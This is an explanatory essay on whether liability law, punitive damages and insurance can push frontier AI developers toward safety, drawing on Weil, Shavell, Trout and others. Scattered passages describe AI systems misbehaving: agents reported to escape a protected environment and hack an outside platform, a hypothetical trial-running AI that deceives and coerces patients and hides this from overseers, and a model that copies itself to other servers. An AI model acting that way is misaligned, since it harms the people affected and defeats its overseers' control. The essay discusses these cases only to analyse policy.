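# Can liability and insurance make frontier AI developers safer? The evidence from cyber insurance

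## How lawsuits and insurance are supposed to make a risky business safer

Tort liability is the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, who enforce it through private lawsuits. Companies buy liability insurance to cover the cost of those lawsuits. Whether the two together make a risky business safer is an old question in law and economics, and it now applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many lawyers and policy researchers argue that these companies will invest in safety if they must pay for the harm their systems do. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reviewed eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, all from one week of October. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI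 disaster could be too big*, reported a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover. Insurers who specialise in AI put the potential liabilities of the biggest developers in the tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, though these insurers have an interest in selling policies. How much safer liability and insurance make developers depends partly on what insurers require in return for coverage.

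### The legal rules

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro who wants to use tort law against AI disasters, described the basic problem in Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A customer buys and uses an OpenAI product, and somebody else gets hurt. The injured person had no part in the sale, so the price leaves out the risk to them. Economists call such unpriced harm to third parties an externality. Four advocacy groups that sued five AI developers in November 2026 cite a recent example in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a supposedly protected environment in July and hacked into an outside company's online platform.

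Lawsuits work better for some externalities than for others. A pedestrian hit by a car can sue the driver, but exhaust fumes harm everybody a little, and Weil thinks a tax on petrol or pollution deals with them better than lawsuits would.

Courts have two main rules for deciding who pays for harm, both defined in *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell's (2005) survey of the economic theory. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires, a standard called due care. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

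Damages come in two forms. Compensatory damages make up the victim's loss, ideally so fully that the victim would be indifferent between the injury with the money and no injury at all. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter. American courts currently award them only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their ratio to the compensatory award. Weil would extend punitive damages to near misses. Instead of damages, the four advocacy groups want an injunction, a court order to stop, which doesn't require putting a dollar value on the harm.

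### One precaution, four situations

In deterrence theory, damages put a price on harm. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of doing $100 million of harm to outsiders, and a precaution costing $2 million a year would cut that chance to 5%. Expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size of the loss) would fall from $10 million a year to $5 million. That saves society more than the precaution costs, so the company ought to take it.

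In Shavell's more general version, the best level of care is the *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm. In the example, the total is $10 million without the precaution and $7 million with it.

The company's behavior depends on who pays. Assume for now that liability is strict, the company can afford the damages, every victim sues and recovers exactly what they lost, and insurers charge no more than they expect to pay in claims.

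| Situation | Company's expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2 million | Skips it |
| Liability, no insurance | $10 million | $2 million + $5 million = $7 million | Takes it |
| Full insurance, flat $10 million premium | $10 million | $10 million + $2 million = $12 million | Skips it |
| Full insurance, premium falls to $5 million with the precaution | $10 million | $5 million + $2 million = $7 million | Takes it |

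Without liability, the company saves $2 million by skipping the precaution, and outsiders bear the harm. Liability moves the whole expected loss onto the company, which then takes the precaution out of self-interest, even if nobody in government knows the precaution exists.

A flat premium removes the incentive to take the precaution, because the company pays $10 million either way and the precaution would only add to its costs. Victims still get compensation, which is valuable, but accidents happen as often as they would without liability. This weaker incentive to avoid a loss once an insurer will pay for it is called moral hazard. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, accept that there is evidence of it for at least some kinds of liability.

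If the insurer cuts the premium by $5 million for a company that takes the precaution, the company again has an incentive to take it. Shavell reaches the same result in general terms: when insurers can observe how much care a company takes and set its premium accordingly, a fully insured company chooses the level of care that is best for society. The expected cost is $7 million a year with or without the policy, but the insured company pays $7 million every year, while the uninsured one pays $2 million in most years and $102 million in a bad one.

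Under these assumptions, even an insurer with perfect information only restores the level of care that liability had already produced. Insurance can improve on that only if the uninsured company was taking too little care, perhaps because its founders were overconfident or because it was racing its competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses "net regulatory effect" to mean that insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and has an obvious interest in finding such an effect. The definition is still fair, because it holds insurers to the demanding standard of less harm than under liability alone.

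### How careful, and how much

The precaution in the example concerns the company's care level, which is how cautiously it does something. Its activity level is how much of it the company does. A driver's care level is how fast and how attentively they drive, and their activity level is how many miles they drive. For an AI developer, testing a model before release is care, and the number of models it releases is activity.

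Strict liability and negligence can lead a company to different decisions about whether to expand a risky business, as Shavell (1980) first showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose the invented company could open a second operation with the same risk and available precaution, and would earn $4 million a year from it before paying for precautions or damages. With the precaution in place, the operation costs society $7 million a year, including $2 million for the precaution itself, so society ends up $3 million worse off. Under strict liability, the company would bear that loss itself, so it doesn't open the operation. Under negligence, a company that has taken the precaution owes nothing if an accident still happens, so it opens the operation and keeps $2 million a year in profit after paying for the precaution.

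The choice between strict liability and negligence matters more when more harm remains after reasonable care. It would have little effect on how much AI developers build if they could remove nearly all the danger by being careful. But under negligence, careful developers don't have to pay for the harm that still occurs, even if the remaining risk is large.

A court also needs more information under negligence than under strict liability, where it needs to know only the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out the best level of care and find out what the company did. The standard of care leaves out any precaution the court cannot observe, and Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror. Many precautions inside an AI company may be just as hard to observe.

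Lawsuits are expensive, too. Shavell cites estimates that the system consumes a dollar or more in legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. He also shows that victims may sue too much or too little, because they weigh their own costs and winnings but ignore the deterrence their suits create. In one of his examples, a harm of 100 is certain unless the injurer takes a precaution costing 1, which cuts the chance of harm to 1%. A lawsuit would cost the victim 200, so no victim sues, the injurer takes no care, and society loses 100. If the injurer had expected a suit, he would have taken the precaution, and the total expected cost, including the occasional trial, would have been 4. This problem is likely when harm is spread thinly over many people, unless they can sue together.

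### What an insurer can do about moral hazard

The flat premium and the falling premium differ in one respect: whether the insurer knows who took the precaution. Finding out is the job of underwriting, the insurer's assessment of an applicant, which decides whether to insure, at what price and on what terms. Insurers have several tools for keeping policyholders careful:

- With a deductible, the company pays the first part of each loss itself.
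- With risk-based premiums, the insurer charges careful companies less than careless ones.
- Monitoring means that the insurer checks, while the policy runs, how the company behaves.
- Conditions of cover oblige the company to follow named practices, and the insurer may reject a claim if it did not.
- An insurer can refuse to insure, which may keep a company out of any business where lenders, customers or the law insist on a policy.

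Deductibles are unusual in that they encourage precautions even when the insurer cannot observe them. If the hypothetical company must pay the first $50 million of a $100 million loss, the precaution cuts its own expected share from $5 million to $2.5 million. That saving exceeds the $2 million cost, so the company takes the precaution. With a deductible of $30 million, the saving is only $1.5 million, so the company does not take it. The break-even deductible is $40 million, which is a lot of risk for a company to keep after buying insurance. Limits on cover have a similar effect for very large losses, because the company pays whatever exceeds the limit.

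Insurers judge the results by the loss ratio, which is the claims they pay divided by the premiums they earn. An insurer with 100 such companies, none of which takes the precaution, collects $1 billion at the flat premium and expects ten accidents costing $1 billion, a loss ratio of 100%. If it gives all 100 the $5 million rate because they wrongly ticked a box saying they had taken the precaution, it collects only $500 million against the same expected claims, and the ratio rises to 200%. Profits by themselves are poor evidence that an insurer has made anyone safer, because it could lower the ratio to 50% by charging the same careless companies $20 million each, without preventing any accidents.

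Insurers do not always use the tools they have. Car insurers come fairly close to the theory. They price by type of car, accident record and miles driven, so their premiums reflect how much people drive as well as how carefully, although Baker and Swedloff found little econometric research on what these practices achieve. Insurers do much less with directors' and officers' insurance, which covers executives and their companies when shareholders sue. Baker and Swedloff cite research by Baker and Sean Griffith between 2005 and 2010, which found that these insurers made only small price distinctions between public companies and did not require preventive measures as a condition of cover. One industry veteran recalled sending a detailed list of recommendations to a customer, who sent it back and did not want a copy on file. Baker and Griffith's explanation is that executives buy the cover with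 shareholders' money and do not want an insurer to supervise them.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that this kind of insurance could help enforce a voluntary industry agreement on AI controls. According to the Hindustan Times, his idea is that an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover executives if staff had reported a safety problem internally. Perhaps it could, but refusing a claim afterwards is different from supervising a company beforehand, and Baker and Griffith found that these insurers did very little supervising.

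### What people disagree about

Nearly every assumption behind the four-row table can be challenged when the company is an AI developer. Weil would apply strict liability to training and deploying advanced models, where courts might otherwise consider only negligence. Under either rule, a plaintiff has to win a case, which may be hard when one company trained the model, another modified it and a third sold it. A more basic doubt is whether lawsuits make companies safer or only better at defending themselves in court. Companies that lose their customers' data have faced such suits for years, so researchers can study whether their security improved.

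Scholars have long disagreed about how well insurers reduce risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that in various areas insurers are better than governments at gathering the information that safety standards need, and could create better incentives. Trout contrasts such successes with failures that dissenters have documented, including insurers that underpriced risk to win market share and insurers that encouraged policyholders to hide information. People who give more weight to the failures tend to prefer government rules or independent certification.

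Much of this depends on whether an insurer can tell a careful company from a careless one at a worthwhile cost. Cyber insurers have had about two decades to learn to do this. Even an insurer that can may have different interests from the public. In the example, claims equal harm because every victim sues and wins. Where many victims never sue, an insurer gains as much from a measure that defeats lawsuits as from one that prevents injuries.

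The arithmetic also depended on accidents striking one company at a time, so that 100 premiums could pay for ten losses. A single fault in a widely used model could cause all the losses at once. In a filing quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Liability without insurance also has a limited effect, since a company with only $30 million to lose would skip the $2 million precaution.

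## The case for strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil wants AI developers to pay for the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless, and for some of the harm they risk but don't cause. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out his plan, which combines strict liability, punitive damages for near misses, and compulsory insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. He was still presenting the plan at Harvard in February 2026.

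Weil starts from the difference between a gamble's cost to the developer and its cost to everyone else. In his interview with Filan, he imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The gamble is worth about $50 billion to the company. Filan mentioned that American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that price, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them costs $80 billion. The company would take the gamble even though the expected harm exceeds the expected profit.

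### Paying for harm without proof of carelessness

Under negligence, a victim has to show that the developer skipped a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, but courts consider only a narrow range of precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

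Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have trained or released the model at all. Suppose a developer does all the standard testing, and somebody then gets around the model's safeguards and uses it to run a massive internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

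Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still leave substantial risk. Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that negligence liability gives developers an incentive only to adopt those practices, whereas strict liability also gives them an incentive to find better ones.

The invented company that adopted a $2 million precaution still causes $5 million of expected harm a year. Suppose its engineers think a new monitoring technique, costing $1 million a year, would cut that harm to $2 million. Under strict liability, the company would save $3 million by spending $1 million. Under negligence it would save nothing, because it doesn't pay for the remaining harm, and a court is unlikely to call it careless for leaving out a technique that nobody else uses. The same reasoning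 applies to delaying a model. Weil would want a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to wait six months if better tools for understanding the model were on the way.

Like Shavell, Weil thinks strict liability would be easier for courts to apply than negligence, which matters in a field as technical as AI. But the punitive damages he proposes would require a much harder estimate.

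Weil proposes using the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which already covers blasting with dynamite. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report from the legal think tank LawAI, describes these as unusual activities that create a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. On the same principle, the owner of a pet tiger is liable if it injures a neighbor. Weil would extend the doctrine to building powerful AI systems that their developers do not understand.

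The analogy depends on how much danger remains after reasonable care. Few people would dispute that dynamite remains dangerous, but experts disagree widely about AI, and a judge would have to settle the question before strict liability could apply. Weil told Filan that extending the doctrine to AI would be a fairly modest legal step, but he doubts that courts will treat any kind of software development as abnormally dangerous unless someone first persuades them of the risk.

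### What strict liability could cost the public

Weil's example of the $100 billion gamble counts only the company's profit as a benefit. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who defends negligence liability, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that general-purpose models also bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer, and that strict liability could lead developers to hold back useful functions.

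Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $10 million, bring outsiders benefits worth $50 million, and cause $20 million of expected harm despite reasonable care. The release would leave society $40 million better off. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $10 million, so it would not release the model. It would release the model under a negligence rule, because it would not have to pay for harm that occurred despite reasonable care.

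Weil replies that governments should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than $10 million would be enough. This seems better in principle than excusing developers from liability, which helps the developer of a dangerous model with no wider benefits as much as the developer of a useful one. But governments would have to identify the benefits and pay for them. Weil says that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That is true only if developers capture most of the benefits or a subsidy makes up the difference.

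Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off even if it made AI products safer. Geistfeld is a law professor at New York University and leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. Many of his colleagues favor strict liability because AI systems are so opaque that victims will rarely be able to prove negligence. He thinks they have overlooked the cost of compensating people through lawsuits. Many victims already have health insurance that covers their injuries. If the developer's liability insurer covers the same injuries, customers pay for both policies, through their own premiums and through higher prices.

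For example, suppose strict liability cuts the expected cost of injuries from $100 to $80 a year per customer, and victims recover the full $80. On the estimates in Shavell's survey, delivering that $80 through the legal system costs at least another $80. Customers pay all $160 through higher prices. On average they get $80 back, much of it for losses that their health insurance had already covered. They have paid $80 in overheads for $20 of extra safety, and would still be worse off if the overheads were half as large.

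Kyle Logue, who co-wrote *Outsourcing Regulation*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same insurance policies. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, he proposes making manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI systems, regardless of fault. One of his reasons is that health and disability insurers don't adjust their premiums to a customer's use of AI products, so customers who rely on that insurance have no financial reason to avoid dangerous ones. He would place the cost on companies because they do respond to it.

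Geistfeld concludes that strict liability hurts people only if the extra safety is worth less than the extra insurance cost. That seems quite possible for common, moderate injuries to customers with good health insurance, but less plausible for the harms that worry Weil most. A bystander who never buys the product doesn't pay the higher price, and the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe could be enormous. Geistfeld's argument is therefore a good reason to limit strict liability to the most dangerous systems, which is roughly what Weil proposes.

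### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Strict liability by itself can't make a developer pay for harm that exceeds everything it owns. A million deaths would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and any further harm would cost it nothing. Weil told Filan that the largest policies cover around $10 billion, though his paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion. In his worst cases, nobody could sue at all, because humanity would be extinct or the courts would have stopped working.

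His solution is to make the developer pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that suggests a much worse one was possible. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from the people in charge. The patients suffer severe side effects and sue. The company didn't want this behavior, and could not have been confident beforehand that the system would misbehave only on this scale.

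Suppose 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would divide the $2 billion among the patients, giving each $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

He gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

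*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

- *S* is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and *CT* is the total harm that the company expects to cause and could pay for.
- *EP* measures how far the precautions that prevent this plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the injury also halves the risk, *EP* is 1. If it cuts the risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.
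- *EA* is the average of that measure across all the harms the company could pay for.

In the clinical trial, *N* is $2 billion and each patient suffered a hundredth of the total harm. If all the injuries are equally good indicators of the catastrophic risk, the last fraction is 1 and each patient gets $20 million.

The last fraction shifts money toward the more alarming injuries. Suppose the system harmed 50 of the patients by deceiving them and the other 50 by miscalculating their doses, with *EP* at 1 for deception and 0.2 for miscalculation. The average *EP* is 0.6, so the total stays at $2 billion, but each deceived patient gets about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million.

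That total doesn't depend on how many people the system hurts. If the company reduces the number of injured patients to ten without changing the catastrophic risk, compensatory damages fall from $10 million to $1 million, but punitive damages stay at $2 billion. If it halves the catastrophic risk instead, it saves $1 billion. Weil designed the formula this way so that a company would gain little from preventing only the small accidents. An important exception is that a company that prevents every small accident pays no punitive damages.

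### Malice and the 200-to-1 ratio

The patients would probably get no punitive damages today, because those require malice or recklessness. Weil described recklessness to Filan as conduct that even a normal unreasonable person would avoid. A company that sincerely believed its system was safe probably wouldn't be reckless in that sense. Weil's plan would have to remove the requirement, since it combines punitive damages with a rule under which victims don't have to prove fault.

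The size of the award is another obstacle. Each patient's $20 million in punitive damages is 200 times the compensatory award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected a ratio of 145 to 1 and wrote that few awards significantly above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. Weil has some support from *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld a ratio of more than 500 to 1 because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But a lawyer advising an AI developer today would not expect a 200-to-1 award to survive an appeal.

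Weil thinks the malice requirement makes little sense if the purpose of punitive damages is deterrence. He follows an argument by Polinsky and Shavell, who wanted courts to raise damages to make up for the cases in which injurers escape liability. If only one victim in ten sues, for instance, each award has to be ten times the harm for the company to pay for all the harm it caused. Catastrophes that no court could deal with are an extreme case of the same problem. Courts never adopted Polinsky and Shavell's rule, and Weil told Filan that nobody should expect them to adopt his.

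Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, made this novelty the first of four objections to the plan. He called the use of punitive damages unprecedented and warned that it might violate due process and would require a major change across all of tort law. Weil concedes most of this, but he thinks the wider effects would be small because regulation already displaces many lawsuits in other fields with catastrophic risks, such as nuclear power.

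Weil now puts more hope in legislation than in judges. A state could pass a law removing the malice requirement. Developers would then have advance notice, which might meet part of the constitutional concern about fairness. But he admits that legislators almost never make it easier to sue, and that some of those he has talked to are afraid of the tech lobby. He hopes that a future crisis will prompt discussion of bans or pauses, which would make his plan look moderate.

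### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Trout also expects courts' estimates of the risk to be ad hoc and erratic, and to miss much of the available information. Weil suggests courts rely on model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and what it tends to do. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of causing it, and another the chance that a capable system would do so. Multiplying a 10% chance of the first by a 2% chance of the second gives the 0.2% in the clinical trial example. Adding up the expected harm from the routes tested gives a minimum for *N*, since the tests may have missed others.

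The result depends heavily on these estimates. If the company's expert persuades the jury that the chances are 1% and 0.2%, the overall risk falls to 0.002% and each patient's punitive award drops from $20 million to $200,000. Another complication is that wrongful death awards in almost every US state leave out the value of a person's life to that person. Weil points out that this rule, taken literally, would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. He doesn't expect a court to go that far, but he would like state legislatures to change the rule.

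Weil answers the general worry by arguing that any policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of the risk's size. Regulators have to make theirs before anything has gone wrong, he adds, while juries can see how the system failed. This advantage is limited, because he also wants *N* to reflect what a reasonable person would have estimated when the company trained or released the model. The accident can show evaluators which dangers to examine, but he says they shouldn't raise their probabilities just because it happened.

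Weil also told Filan that juries can be noisy as long as they aren't biased, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. This works for a company that can afford every award. But suppose the correct award is $2 billion, and half of juries award nothing while the other half award $4 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with only $2 billion to lose pays just $1 billion on average. Noise then weakens deterrence even if juries are right on average, especially for companies with few assets.

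A fixed formula would reduce the noise. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed one that uses a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone and raises punitive damages for each item that applies to an AI accident. Weil finds the list arbitrary and doubts it would limit juries' discretion much, since many items aren't yes-or-no questions. He would welcome a better formula with numbers that are easier to estimate, and thinks a legislature could require juries to use it, but he doesn't believe anyone knows enough to write one yet.

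This uncertainty strengthens Trout's most practical objection, that companies may find lawyers a better investment than safety research. With $2 billion at stake, a company saves $1 billion by halving either the jury's estimate of the risk or the risk itself. If experts and lawyers can halve the estimate for $50 million, while halving the risk would take $500 million of research, the company has an obvious reason to hire lawyers. Trout asserts this danger without offering evidence, and nobody can yet test it on punitive damages for AI. Weil's plan works only to the extent that a jury can tell a company that made its system safer from one that hired a better expert. Trout would replace the lawsuits with a fee that developers pay to the government in advance, according to their risk.

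### If the warnings never come

The remaining objection on Trout's list is that injuries correlated with catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Weil calls these injuries warning shots and agrees that his plan depends on them. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he writes that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten they can cover only up to ten times that loss. If the largest insurable loss is $10 billion, the limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion.

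In the clinical trial example, a $2 billion award matches the expected cost of the catastrophe only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If the accident had a 10% chance of happening, the company expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To correct for this, the formula has to use the harm expected at the time of release ($1 million) instead of the harm that occurred ($10 million). Each patient would then receive $200 million, and the total would be $20 billion, twice the limit Weil gave for the largest insurance policies. He suggests that courts could use the harm that occurred, which would be easier but would leave the company paying a tenth of what it should.

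Weil gives some reasons to expect warnings. A system might have no goal beyond finishing its clinical trial, and so no reason to avoid getting caught afterwards. Another might attempt something far more ambitious and fail. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents may be a real example. He also stresses that for the plan to work, a company only has to expect that a warning shot is likely. If the threat of punitive damages works perfectly, courts might never award any. But a company that expects its system either to behave well or to cause a disaster with no warning has little to fear from the plan.

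A developer might also find it cheaper to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings than to remove the underlying danger. It could, for instance, train a model not to deceive patients in clinical trials without fixing the underlying cause of the deception. If that stopped every small accident, the company would owe no punitive damages and the public would get no warning. In an online discussion, Weil accepted that this is a real problem and replied that the formula should give heavy weight to *EP*. Punitive damages would then apply mainly to injuries whose cheapest remedies also reduce the catastrophic risk.

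His published formula doesn't fully do this, because it divides *EP* by the average. If every injury has an *EP* of 0.2, the fraction is still 1 and the company still owes the whole $2 billion, so it has a $2 billion incentive to suppress those injuries cheaply. The formula moves money between victims but doesn't reduce the total when every available injury is a poor guide to the danger. Dropping the average would reduce the reward for suppression, but the company would then pay for only part of the risk.

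Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits, even without punitive damages, to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies heavily on them to do so. Under Weil's plan, a developer's own test results could become evidence for a higher *N*. Weil partly guards against this by counting information that the developer should have had as well as what it did have. But it may still be very hard to prove what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

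### Races and shared research

*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) names safety research as the main gap in what liability can achieve. Whoever discovers a way to make AI systems safer usually can't keep it secret or collect the full benefit, because others can use it too. Suppose five developers would each save $10 million in damages from a discovery that costs $30 million. Together they would save $50 million, but none of them would pay for it alone. This weakens one of the best arguments for strict liability, that it rewards companies for finding new safety measures. It does reward measures that fit one company's own systems, but it gives less reward for basic research that would help all of them. Weil recommends prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy, and his original paper proposes putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

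A developer that speeds up a race with its competitors may not be held liable for the harm that results. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and a system that OpenAI releases too early hurts somebody. The victim might sue OpenAI, but Weil thinks it implausible that a court would hold Meta liable. Strict liability would still give OpenAI a reason to slow down. That reason would be weaker if the first company to reach some level of capability stood to win most of the market, because the expected profit might then exceed even very large expected damages.

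## The case for insurers as private regulators

Some scholars think insurers could help with shared safety research and races between developers, where strict liability leaves gaps. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the general case for insurers as private regulators in 2012, and Trout applied it to frontier AI in December 2025. Nobody disputes that insurers try to limit the moral hazard their policies create. The more ambitious claim is that insurance can make a company safer than liability alone would.

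Ben-Shahar and Logue base their case on the information that insurers collect to set premiums. In a condensed version of their article for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators' pay doesn't depend on performance. *Outsourcing Regulation* uses home insurance as one example. Most buyers can't tell how well a house would survive a fire, a windstorm or an earthquake, and the federal government mostly leaves building standards to states and local authorities. Property insurers have rated local building codes and lobbied for stricter ones.

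Insurers' reasons for wanting to reduce risk are less obvious, since people pay them to take it on. Trout summarizes the reasons Ben-Shahar and Logue give. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money on every claim it prevents. Lower risk also allows lower premiums, which attract customers from rivals. Large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it. Customers who are willing to take precautions also tend to be the ones an insurer wants.

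Trout's own contribution is a two-step test. He first looks for distortions that leave companies too careless despite liability, then asks whether insurers have the means and motive to correct them.

### Why AI developers might take too little care

Trout finds few such distortions where the victims are the developer's own customers. Chatbots often state falsehoods as fact, for example, but developers already have a strong reason to fix this, since doing so would win business from rivals. He worries much more about rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because preventing them wins a developer few customers. One example is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes.

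He emphasizes the race for market share most. As evidence that developers neglect rare disasters, he cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and the survey measured opinions rather than spending. But the evidence is consistent with the theory that competing companies spend first on whatever helps them win.

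Insurance does not automatically fix this, as Trout acknowledges. Suppose the invented company's $2 million precaution would also delay a product and cost $20 million in lost sales. The company would skip the precaution with or without insurance, because the precaution saves only $5 million a year, either in expected damages if the company is uninsured or in premiums if it is insured.

The insurer therefore has to do more than price the risk accurately. It could, for example, make the precaution a condition of cover. It has no share in the profits from an early release, so it might insist on the precaution when the company would not take it otherwise. But it could also accept the careless company and charge it $10 million. And if it did insist, the company could go without insurance, unless it needed the policy for some other reason. Homeowners usually need insurance to get a mortgage, and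 most American states require drivers to carry it. Trout thinks the government would probably have to require frontier developers to carry it too.

Insurers have a clearer advantage in safety research. An insurer that covered all five developers in the earlier example would save $50 million in claims from the $30 million discovery, so it could profit by funding the research. American car insurers did something like this when they jointly funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Trout thinks insurers might pay for tests of dangerous capabilities, or for methods of controlling AI systems that their developers can't fully trust. He doesn't expect them to pay for entirely new ways of building AI that are irrelevant to their customers' existing products.

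Developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, public and regulatory backlash hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects a similar reaction to a serious AI accident. Each developer would bear only part of that harm, so each has an incentive to leave precautions to the others. The problem would remain even if every developer meant well. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be 41%.

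An ordinary liability insurer is poorly suited to correcting this distortion because it pays for injuries to outsiders, not for its customers' lost sales. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, because an accident at one member developer would hurt the others.

The last major distortion is overconfidence. Many AI developers are young companies, and venture capital rewards founders for taking large risks. Trout adds that the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers are older companies whose business is estimating risk, and European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

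Suppose the invented company's founders believe that the chance of a $100 million accident is 2% a year, when it is really 10%. They expect the precaution to halve the risk, saving $1 million a year, so they won't spend $2 million on it. An insurer that knows the true risk would offer a $5 million discount for taking the precaution, which would make it worthwhile for an insured company. But insurance and the precaution would together cost $7 million a year, and the founders expect to lose only $2 million a year with neither. Unless they were very afraid of a large loss, they would buy neither. The companies whose judgment insurers could most improve are therefore the least likely to buy insurance.

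The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that companies may be unable to pay large damages. Trout was surprised to find this less important than these other problems. He based that conclusion on the companies' finances in 2025 and a liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover.

### Fire, electricity, cars and factories

Trout (2026) gives four historical cases in which he thinks insurers made a new danger manageable, in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe three of them in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works. AIUC develops the standards, audits and risk models that AI insurers would need, so all three stand to gain if policymakers and customers accept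 the argument. Trout says he completed his research before joining AIUC and that the company did not fund it.

In his academic article, he notes that AIUC and similar start-ups had so far covered only small and medium-sized accidents involving customers, where he thinks insurance has the least potential to make AI safer. Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about this market. They argue that small AI companies need insurance to win contracts with large businesses and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it.

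The oldest case is fire insurance. Philadelphia's population grew tenfold in the 1700s, and its closely packed wooden houses often burned. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual there in 1752, which encouraged building in brick, spread advice on fire prevention and improved firefighting equipment. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbors but gets no reward for it. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from that protection, because it would have to pay for every house a fire reached. When electricity brought new fire hazards, insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study them, write standards and certify products.

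Both examples show insurers taking safety seriously, although Trout and colleagues give no figures for how many fires the insurers prevented. Both also involve property insurance, which covers the policyholder's own losses. Liability insurers, unlike fire insurers, can reduce their payouts by defeating victims' lawsuits, so their interests may differ more from the public's.

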